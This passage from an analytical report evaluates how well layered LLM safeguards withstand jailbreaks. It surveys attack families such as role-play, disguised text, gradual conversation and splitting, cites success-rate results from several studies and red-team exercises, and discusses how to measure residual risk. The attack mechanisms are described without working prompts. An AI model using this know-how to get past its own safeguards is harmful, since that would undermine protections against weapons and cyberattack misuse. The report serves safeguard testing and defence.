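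Those accounts, which were not searching for jailbreaks, averaged about 670 exchanges each, presumably because most of their requests looked ordinary. A jailbreak search sets off the classifiers repeatedly. If each account were banned after 20 tries, a search of 660,000 queries would need 33,000 accounts, more than Anthropic attributed to all three companies together. Bans are therefore a serious obstacle when the other layers make the search long, but they hinder an attacker little if a few thousand tries are enough.

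A developer can make account bans more effective by connecting accounts that belong to the same search for a jailbreak. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since it doubts that better classifiers alone could stop its technique. If the developer notices that 100 accounts are sending variations on one prompt, it can close them all before the attacker has used up the 20 tries on each.

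Strict bans also harm legitimate users. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, a programmer who sends 100 such requests a day will collect about ten flags in ten days. A developer with a wide safety margin therefore has to judge whether a user's flags look like a search for a jailbreak. If it only counts flags, it will ban the security researchers and biologists it most wants to keep.

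The evidence that bans stop real searches for jailbreaks is indirect. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. By the end, according to OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, so an ordinary user trying this would probably have lost their account. But OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers. This was sensible because it let them find more flaws, but it meant that nobody observed how far an attacker would have got before losing access, or whether they would have come back with another account.

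### From a research pipeline to a commercial system

FAR.AI's 71 per cent may overstate the danger to commercial systems. McKenzie and colleagues point out that their models were probably much smaller than the ones large developers use and that, unlike Anthropic, they didn't train their filters on extensive generated data. Their best filter was a general-purpose public model with a short set of instructions and examples. The attacker could also see which layer had blocked each attempt, and the pipeline had only an input filter, a model and an output filter, with no monitoring or bans to interrupt the attack.

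The test favoured the defence in another respect, because the researchers let the filters block 15 per cent of harmless requests. Paying customers would not tolerate that, so a commercial filter of the same quality would have to let more harmful requests through.

FAR.AI has since tested commercial systems too. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that its testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before the model's release, although those safeguards were stronger than the ones on earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI mitigated the problem before releasing GPT-5. Layered filters can therefore fail against a determined specialist in commercial systems as well as in research pipelines. But real-time safeguards don't include later monitoring or account bans, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI would have caught an ordinary customer who was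 searching for a jailbreak.

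## What makes an attack family new, and how to test against families not yet seen

No fixed list of attacks can include what a determined specialist invents next. When a developer learns of a bypass, it needs to know whether the technique is a variation on something its safeguards already handle or works for a reason they weren't designed to address. The developer can respond to a variation by improving an existing defence, but a technique that works for a new reason may require a different kind of defence, and the developer can infer little from its earlier tests about how exposed it is.

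### Sorting attacks by cause

An attack family consists of jailbreaks that work for the same reason, but a reader can't see the reason in a prompt. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that many later classifications build on. In *competing objectives*, the model's training to follow instructions or to continue text plausibly conflicts with its training to refuse. In *mismatched generalisation*, the model has learned an ability from a huge body of text, but its much narrower safety training never covered requests that use the ability. For example, it might follow instructions written in a computer encoding without having learned to refuse harmful ones in that form.

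The researchers tested their explanations by changing only the part of each prompt that they thought made the attack work. One attack dictated an agreeable opening for the reply, and GPT-4 complied with 22 per cent of 32 harmful requests. When the dictated opening was a neutral greeting, it complied with 6 per cent. Another attack imposed rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal. It worked on 25 per cent of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. A tester can use the same method to check whether a new jailbreak belongs to a known family. If it does, removing the feature that defines the family should mostly stop it working.

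The causes are still uncertain. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly, because the companies keep the details of their models private, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the specific reasons safeguards fail are insufficiently understood. Two causes are also too few for testing, because nearly every jailbreak fits one or the other, so almost none would count as new. The following grouping is finer, though some of its boundaries are a matter of judgement.

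| Family | Why it works |
|---|---|
| Role-play and imposed rules | Following the user's instructions competes with refusing |
| Respectable framing | The request resembles research, history or crime prevention |
| Disguised text | The model can read a cipher, rare language or odd spelling that the safeguards don't recognise |
| Many examples | The model imitates a long series of compliant answers in the prompt |
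| Gradual conversation | Each message goes only a little further than the last |
| Splitting | No single exchange contains the harm |
| Machine-optimised text | The model or classifier reacts to text that means nothing to a human reader |
| Unusual settings | Safety training covered the normal way of choosing each word, and the attacker changes it |

Other classifications sort attacks by how the attacker produces them. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 techniques into six categories. The attacker can copy a prompt from the internet, disguise the request, mutate an existing jailbreak automatically, improve a prompt using feedback from each attempt, train a model to write prompts, or leave the request alone and change the model's settings. The researchers tried the techniques on up to nine models, then tested most of them again with eight defences running together.

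| Technique | Category in *JailbreakRadar* | Uses a human-written jailbreak | Success with no added defence | Success with all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Copied from the internet | Yes | 62% | 0% |
| LAA | Automatic mutation | Yes | 87% | 0% |
| MasterKey | Trained attack model | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| GCG | Feedback | No | 57% | 2% |
| TAP | Feedback | No | 65% | 19% |
| Base64 | Disguise | No | 16% | 2% |
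| DrAttack | Disguise | No | 63% | 36% |

The categories predict these results poorly. Seven techniques from three categories fell to zero, and what they have in common is that they all start from jailbreaks that people had written and shared. One filter, PromptGuard, was enough to bring each of them down to 1 per cent or less. (PromptGuard flagged every harmless request in Xin and colleagues' study, but here it let most TAP prompts through, so it wasn't simply flagging everything.)

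Techniques within the same category can behave very differently. A filter that looks for improbable text cut GCG's success from 57 to 9 per cent but didn't affect TAP, because GCG adds strings that look like gibberish, while TAP writes ordinary prose. What the finished prompt is like is a better guide to whether a defence will stop it than how the attacker produced it.

The success rates are less reliable than the differences between them. The models answered 42 per cent of the questions without any jailbreak, because many were about subjects, such as political campaigning, that companies' policies restrict but models often discuss. The Base64 attack, which uses a common computer encoding, succeeded less often than asking the questions directly.

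*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks partly by strategy and partly by how much access the attacker needs. Access shows who could carry out an attack. If a method needs the model's internal parameters, for example, an attacker can't run it directly against a closed commercial model. But two attacks that need the same access may have nothing else in common, so a developer can't assume that a defence against one will work on the other.

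Grouping attacks also reduces the amount of testing needed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* uses a few representative attacks to limit the number of attack and defence combinations. This is sensible, but a representative attack is informative only if the others in its group behave like it. A developer who chose Base64 to represent disguised requests would have concluded that the eight defences stop nearly all such requests, and would have missed DrAttack, which replaces words that reveal the request's intent with harmless-looking ones.

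### Rewordings, combinations and new abilities

A reworded version of an old jailbreak stays in its family, even if it gets past a filter that stopped the original. The filter had learned the wording, not what made the attack work. A safeguard can also have the opposite fault and refuse a form of prompt whatever its content. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 apparently did this in Wei and colleagues' tests. Role-play attacks never worked on it, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way.

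A combination of two old techniques is harder to classify. On Claude v1.3, three simple techniques worked on 0, 16 and 38 per cent of the requests. Even if no request fell to more than one of them, they would account for only

$$0 + 16 + 38 = 54\%.$$

A single prompt that combined all three worked on 66 per cent of the 32 requests. It therefore worked on at least 12 per cent, or about four requests, where none of the three worked alone. The same can't be shown for GPT-4, because the combination worked on 56 per cent and the separate rates add up to 81.

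*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a hypothesis that would explain the result on Claude. Combining techniques takes a prompt further from anything in the safety training, so a model may resist each technique alone but fail against both together. If so, a combination isn't a new family, because it works for reasons already known, but it still needs its own test. The eight families in the table above make 28 pairs, which is a manageable number, and 56 groups of three.

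A technique that depends on a new ability doesn't necessarily start a new family. In Wei and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave confused or irrelevant replies to 91 per cent of requests in Base64 and harmful answers to 3 per cent. GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model in the study, could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34 per cent. The vulnerability was new, but as with other disguised text, it arose because the model could read something that its safety training hadn't covered.

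Attacks that fill the prompt with many examples are a better candidate for a new family. They require a model that can take in a very long prompt and learn from the examples in it, and neither disguise nor role-play explains why they work.

In both cases, an attack that failed on the old model can succeed on its replacement, so a developer should rerun old failures whenever it releases a more capable model. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023 that GPT-5 might be able to follow a cipher that GPT-4 could not follow reliably. When Chen and colleagues later tried 15 techniques on GPT-5, ciphers succeeded most often, at 61 per cent, compared with 15 per cent on OpenAI's earlier o1. Wei and colleagues also argue that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read an encoding can't flag the content it hides.

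### The average, the worst family and the requests that survive

A developer who has tested several families needs some way to summarise the results. Suppose a tester tries $m$ families on $n$ harmful requests, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if family $j$ gets a harmful answer to request $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Three summaries are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst family} = \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ij},$$

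$$\text{survival} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \prod_j (1-a_{ij}).$$

The average is the success rate over all attempts, and the worst-family figure is the success rate of the most effective family. Survival is the share of requests for which every family fails, so higher is better. The results below are invented and cover two systems, with three families and five requests.

| Request | Families that beat system A | Families that beat system B |
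|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play, disguise, splitting | Role-play |
| 2 | Role-play, disguise, splitting | Disguise |
| 3 | None | Splitting |
| 4 | None | None |
| 5 | None | None |
| **Average success** | 6 of 15 = 40% | 3 of 15 = 20% |
| **Worst family** | 2 of 5 = 40% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| **Survival** | 3 of 5 = 60% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

An attacker who tries all three families gets an answer to three of the five requests on system B but only two on system A, where the families all succeed on the same requests. Yet system B looks twice as safe on the first two measures.

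The right measure depends on the attacker. The survival rate fits someone who wants one particular answer and has time to try everything. The result for the worst family is more relevant when attackers share whatever works best, as they do online. The average fits an attacker who picks a technique at random, which is rarely a realistic threat. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, a study of altered pictures in image recognition, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) considered the average less appropriate for security than the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst alteration for each picture. That error rate is the counterpart of the survival rate.

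Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 show how much three measures of attack success can differ. Their published figures for 28 techniques average to a success rate of about 17 per cent, but the best technique succeeded on 84 per cent of the requests, and every request succeeded with at least one technique. The average is low partly because the list includes versions that the researchers had deliberately weakened as controls. Adding weak attacks lowers the average. Additional attacks can raise the other two measures but not lower them, so a developer should compare systems on those measures only when testers used the same attacks on both.

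The ranking of real systems can also depend on whether we compare their average or worst results. Across Chen and colleagues' 15 techniques, the average attack success rate was 21 per cent for o1 and 28 per cent for GPT-5. But o1's highest rate was 73 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5, and came from an automated attacker that adapts over a long conversation. A developer who compared only the averages would choose o1, despite its larger single weakness. These results are for separate techniques, and grouping them into families might change the ranking.

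Errors by the judge can also change which attack family looks worst. Chen and colleagues had 19 automated judges score the same answers from Vicuna, a small open model. The measured success rate of one technique stayed between 49 and 51 per cent across all the judges, while that of GCG ranged from 0 to 95 per cent, so GCG could count as the worst attack or the most harmless one depending on the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore examines whether six widely used judges behave consistently across attack families, as well as comparing them with people.

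Whether a request stays blocked also depends on the number of attempts. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A request that stays blocked after one attempt from every family may well not stay blocked after ten from each.

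### Testing on a family left out

All three measures describe attacks the tester already has. To estimate how a safeguard will do against others, a developer can leave some attacks out of its training and then test it on those. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this for image recognition in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 models against various kinds of image alteration and proposed a score based on six kinds, including artificial fog and snow, that developers should use only for testing. A score of 100 means roughly that a model resists an attack as well as models trained against it.

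Training harder against a known attack could make a model worse at resisting others. When Kang and colleagues increased the strength of one common alteration in training, the score against it rose from 72 to 89, but the average score on the six reserved attacks fell from 42 to 38. Training against several kinds of attack at once doesn't fully solve the problem either. Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained this way usually made 5 to 10 per cent more errors than models trained against each kind alone. *Position* (2024), on the same field, notes that researchers understand little about which other attacks a given defence will stop.

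For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to train and tune a safeguard on every family but one, fix its thresholds, and then test it on the family left out. The developer repeats this for every family and reports each result separately. The test should include harmless requests that resemble the hidden family, such as ordinary questions in a rare language, because otherwise a safeguard that blocks anything unfamiliar will get a perfect score.

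How a developer groups attacks into families determines whether the test measures performance on unseen families. If the developer trained on jailbreaks copied from the internet and held out Chu and colleagues' automatically mutated ones, the held-out attacks would be altered copies of attacks like those in the training data.

### Unseen variants and unseen families

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of how quickly a defence can adapt, holds out variants of attacks rather than whole families. It tests how much a developer can learn from a few examples of a new jailbreak. The researchers used six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradually escalating conversations and prompts containing many examples, and showed the defence as few as one successful attack from each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy for different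 harmful requests, which the researchers used to train the defence. They tested five defence methods on systems built around three language models.

The strongest method retrained an input classifier. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Much of this reduction came from training on imitations of the examples. Across both sets of attacks, about 12 per cent succeeded without the imitations and about 1.3 per cent with the full number of them. The classifier refused hardly any more harmless requests than before. These results are encouraging for a developer who has to patch a system after a report.

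Peng and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for unseen variants of known attack strategies, not for new kinds of attack. In the cipher strategy, the defence learned from some codes and faced another. In the many-examples strategy, it faced prompts with more examples. The most novel variant was a gradual conversation in code, which combines two strategies the defence had already seen. The fifteenfold reduction is therefore evidence about rewordings and a few combinations. Since even these variants were much harder to stop than attacks of exactly the kind observed, a new family would presumably be harder still.

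More recent studies do leave whole families out of training, and report much better results than the work on images would suggest. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts selected components inside the model. The defence rejected 96.4 per cent of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and 96.6 per cent when trained on plain requests and two families of jailbreaks. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.3 per cent, and on machine-optimised ones alone 97.2 per cent.

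One possible explanation is that the defence learns to recognise the harm in a request and relies little on the form of the attack, which would be a good reason to expect it to generalise. But the rejection rates are averages, so the rate for one family could be much lower. The defence also wrongly refused about 10 per cent of requests in a test of excessive refusals, and its developers ran the evaluation themselves.

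*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports results for a detector tested on each of four attack families without having trained on that family. The detector caught 99.98 per cent of the attacks on average and flagged no harmless prompts. The attacks tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions to a model, which is a narrower goal than getting help with any of a wide range of harms. The four families are also named after the research tools or papers that the attacks come from. Because these tools all try to extract the same kind of text, their attacks may well work for the same reason. If so, the detector had already trained on attacks of the same kind as those in the test.

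Another approach is to build a detector with no jailbreaks in its training data, so that every family is a held-out one. The defence in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares the model's internal computations on a new prompt with those on a small set of harmless and openly malicious prompts. The researchers measure the chance that an attack both gets a harmful answer and escapes detection as

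$$\text{attack success rate} \times (1 - \text{detection rate}).$$

The product of the two rates is a better measure than either rate alone. But if the detection rate is measured on all attempts, the product is too low whenever the model and the detector share weaknesses. The same problem applies to any two layers that share weaknesses.

### MLCommons' resilience gap

Developers can also compare their systems on a common set of attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces standard tests for AI, has published an early version of a jailbreak benchmark. It first measures how safely a system responds to 1,200 ordinary prompts across 12 categories of harm. It then applies jailbreaks and grades the answers in the same way. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* lists role-playing, misdirection and encoding among the types of jailbreak used. The *resilience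 gap* is the difference between the ordinary and jailbreak results, for each category and overall. None of the 39 models tested had a jailbreak score equal to its ordinary safety rating.

The gap measures how much an attack changes a system's behaviour, and a system with a small gap can still be unsafe. Suppose one system gives safe answers to 98 per cent of plain requests and 88 per cent under attack, while another gives 75 and 70. The second system's gap is 5 points rather than 10, but it gives unsafe answers under attack two and a half times as often. The score under attack is therefore the better measure of how dangerous a system is. The gap is more useful to a developer, since it helps distinguish weakness against jailbreaks from a general failure to refuse.

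The benchmark is also a weak test for new families, because it uses attacks that are already public. This makes the test repeatable, but developers can train on the same attacks. The benchmark also covers only some known families. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* notes that the AILuminate tests, which include this benchmark, use single prompts. Cisco compared 15 models on single prompts and on longer conversations, and for eight of them the attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18 per cent of the time with one prompt and 73 per cent over a conversation, while the success rate against Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 points lower in conversations. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it benefits from finding weaknesses, but a bias towards alarming results wouldn't explain why some models did better in conversations. A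 good result on single prompts therefore can't replace a test of gradual conversation.

### What a held-out family can't represent

A family that a tester leaves out is still a known one. The safeguard's designers probably knew about it, even if they kept it out of the training data, and may have chosen a design that handles it. The underlying language model may have learned about the technique from published papers. A future family may depend on an ability that no current model has, in which case nobody can test against it today.

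The number of families also limits what the results can show. Suppose a safeguard passes the test on all $m$ families that a developer holds out, and that future families are like a random draw from the same source. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that the share of families it would fail on is no more than $q$, where

$$(1-q)^m = 0.05.$$

$q$ is 53 per cent with four families, 31 per cent with eight and still 14 per cent with twenty. Testing more prompts from the same families doesn't change these figures, so even the nearly perfect scores on four kinds of prompt-leakage attack are compatible with failure on half of all new kinds. The assumption of a random draw is also optimistic, because attackers look for families that the safeguards don't cover.

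A stricter test is to freeze a safeguard and try it on families that researchers publish afterwards, since nobody can have tuned it to them. The developer has to wait for the result, and the test still leaves out techniques that attackers keep to themselves. The developer can shorten the wait by paying outside specialists to look for new reasons a jailbreak might work, and by checking whether the safeguards also have each ability that a new model gains, such as reading another encoding.

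## What tests of the whole system show

Specialists who attack the running service with every layer switched on can also tell a developer how much work it takes to beat all the layers. The amount of work is a better measure of a layered defence than an attack success rate, because attackers who fail can try again until they run out of time, money, accounts or patience. Beating some of the layers therefore matters to the extent that it reduces the work that remains.

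### Measures of effort

Testers report effort in expert hours, queries, money, or the number of universal jailbreaks they found in a search of fixed size. An hour of a specialist's work counts for more than an hour of a hobbyist's, and one person working for six months learns things that a thousand people trying for an hour each do not. The number of queries matters most where the developer bans accounts, because each blocked query gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. UK AISI's automated search against Anthropic's classifiers, for example, cost only about $330 but took some 660,000 queries. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but the number found shows how common a system's weaknesses are, although variations on a single trick can inflate the count.

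According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Rankings of systems based on figures from different testers may therefore be unreliable.

### What counts as universal

Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks because, as Sharma and colleagues explain, an untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon has many questions and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. So they need a technique that gets detailed, accurate answers nearly every time. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where one working exploit may be enough.

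Testers use different thresholds for a successful jailbreak. Anthropic's bug bounty for Constitutional Classifiers, which paid outsiders to find flaws, used ten questions. The UK government's press release on UK AISI's results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the threshold without giving a number. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's comparison of models from four companies, sets a percentage for each domain.

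| Test | What the attacker has to unlock | Bar for "universal" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | All ten, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives |
| UK AISI | A model's safety rules | "A general way of getting round" them |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | 72 requests in one domain | At least 75 per cent, or 54 of the 72 |

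A technique that unlocks eight of Anthropic's ten questions would not meet the bounty's standard, although unlocking the same share of requests would meet FAR.AI's. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale grades scope instead of setting a single cut-off. According to Tom's Hardware, scores range from zero, for a jailbreak that works on one specific action or target, to three, for one that works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

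### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

For the bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, nobody got answers to more than six.

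One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to the bug that let users receive text after the classifier had flagged it. They didn't count it, because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but in a test of the whole system it would count as a successful attack.

The result also comes from a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested the later, usable version with automated attacks that they had kept out of its training. It refused over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system in a test with eight levels of questions. Four people passed every level, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours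 on the prototype without finding one, but that did not rule out a success on another version within days.

The successor system faced a wider range of testers. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. They thank UK AISI, the US government's CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, as well as the people who took part through HackerOne. As with the bounty, the total number of hours is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the testing specialists did.

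### UK AISI's figures over time

UK AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, so it can compare one generation with the next. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two models released six months apart. The later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

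This is good evidence that a developer can make a large improvement quickly, but weak evidence of a trend, because it compares only two models and applies to certain categories of request. UK AISI also found that safeguards varied between models and that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. A delay of several hours might stop someone acting on impulse, but it would make little difference to a group that spends months planning an attack.

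Automation also makes expert hours a less informative measure of robustness. Building a tool such as UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking takes skill, but anyone who has the tool can rerun the search with fewer expert hours.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before release

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested it with an internal red team and an external bug bounty. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company said that testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic ran the tests and reported the outcome itself, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

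OpenAI relied more on automation. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in the equivalent of an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. One such chip would need about 80 years to do this. This measure of OpenAI's effort doesn't show how hard it was to find a jailbreak.

The card also includes a jailbreak evaluation where the attacker adapts during a conversation. OpenAI ran it on the model without the full set of production safeguards, so it measures one layer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did about as well as GPT-5.5. Any large improvement in the whole system would therefore have to come mostly from other layers, such as the new classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an answer midway.

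According to Penligent, a security vendor, the card states that UK AISI, an outside tester, still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and the model seemed to lose little of its ability. The news site Forkast also reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for this kind of work. Penligent adds that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but that UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

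### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard makes companies easier to compare, because the researchers ran the same attacks on every model. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own to that total. The list has 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways of transforming the content, and six follow-up messages. They rewrote published prompts instead of copying them, because developers patch widely shared wordings.

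Each attack in this test combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

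1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54.

The early stages probably discarded few universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on 75 per cent of requests has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight.

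| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The raw counts understate what expertise added, because the expert wrote half as many attacks. Each expert attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both kinds of attack mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. A developer with a weak system could therefore use a cheap random search to find which domains need work.

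FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. An attack needed to be universal in only one domain to count, most of the random ones were universal in just one, and none of them was universal in biology. The "hundredfold" gap between models applies only to the comparison with Grok, since the floor of $14,200 is about 245 times Grok's figure but 51 times Gemini's.

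The dollar figures depend on the method of calculation. The $58 is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who wants only one, tries each attack on a few requests before paying to confirm it, and gains little from near-duplicates. Both measures rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. The summary lists cybersecurity as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but on the second measure a jailbreak there costs $206, more than in any other domain where Grok failed.

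### Which layers held

The leaderboard's appendix contains some evidence about layers. The researchers sent each system the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded the share it blocked before the model began to answer. The table gives these rates, averaged over the study's two sets of requests, next to the second cost estimate.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked early | Cost to jailbreak | Grok 4.5 blocked early | Cost to jailbreak |
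|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 99% | None found | 82% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cybersecurity | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology was the only domain where either system blocked most plain requests early and the only one where neither had a universal jailbreak. Fable 5, which had no universal jailbreak in any domain, blocked every plain request in all five. These results are consistent with the case for screening requests outside the model. But GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1 per cent of plain chemistry requests early and still resisted every chemistry attack, so its refusal training or a later check must have been enough.

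The biology result has another possible explanation, which is that the automated judge missed successes. It agreed with people on 89 per cent of 600 answers and rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed 24 per cent of the true jailbreaks overall and 33 per cent in biology. A jailbreak that got a usable answer to every biology request would then score about

$$72 \times (1 - 0.33) \approx 48,$$

which is below the bar of 54. The judge's errors probably cluster in borderline answers, so a strong jailbreak might lose fewer points than this. Ten expert-guided attacks did pass the bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

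The same problem is less likely to explain the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. When people checked 200 random answers from slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreak that the judge had missed.

Before this test, FAR.AI had already attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI had fixed the problems FAR.AI found. Both developers may therefore have trained against attacks resembling the ones in this test. If so, their systems are still robust to those attacks, but the result is less informative about attacks that neither they nor FAR.AI has thought of.

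The attack counts also don't show which layer stopped each attempt. The count would be zero whether only one classifier stopped every attempt or every layer would have. A universal jailbreak in this test is not a complete defeat either, because Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, and their cost formula leaves out accounts lost to bans.

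### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results with a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. A developer meets it if no known or easily found attack of the kinds tested can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use and have described publicly.

Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against cheap combinations of known techniques that their competitors' systems resisted, which is hard to excuse. A pass rules out much less, because Timm and colleagues excluded *dynamic* attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. They cite the cost of running these attacks at scale, and give Boundary Point Jailbreaking as an example.

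Each new model also has to be tested, even if the previous one passed. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but in every other domain it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. All four companies have since released newer models, several of which appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so the July ranking may no longer hold.

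### What finding nothing means

The formula for held-out attack families also applies to FAR.AI's random attacks. If a share $p$ of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks and 1,000 draws include none, the upper limit on $p$, with 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. Gemini's rate of 1.8 per cent is six times the limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between the models isn't luck. But 0.3 per cent of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so a model that recorded zero in this test could still be vulnerable to a very large number of jailbreaks.

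The limit is also higher for any single kind of attack. Each core strategy received about 43 of the 1,000 random draws, and finding nothing in 43 draws is consistent with a rate of up to 6.7 per cent. This calculation can't be applied to the 500 expert-guided attacks, because one person chose them and they aren't a random sample.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit for tests that report hours, if jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate.

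| Test that found no universal jailbreak | Size of the search | Still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's random attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,000 draws | One in about 330 combinations |
| One core strategy within that test | 43 draws | One in about 15 |
| Fable 5 before release | 1,000 hours | One in about 330 hours |
| Anthropic's bug bounty for Constitutional Classifiers | 4,720 hours (estimate) | One in about 1,600 hours |

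For one person working full time, 330 hours is about eight weeks. The calculations based on hours are less reliable than the others because people differ in skill and learn as they go. A specialist's fourth week may be far more productive than their first.

The floor of $14,200 also comes from the rule of three. A search that finds nothing has no cost per jailbreak, so the researchers calculated the cost as if the pool had contained three. They say they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. This claim is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost. If one combination in 330 worked, an attacker would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one within the first 100 draws, for less than a third of the average cost. The floor is also the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology results of the two weaker models, because it reflects the size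 of the search, so it can't be used to rank them.

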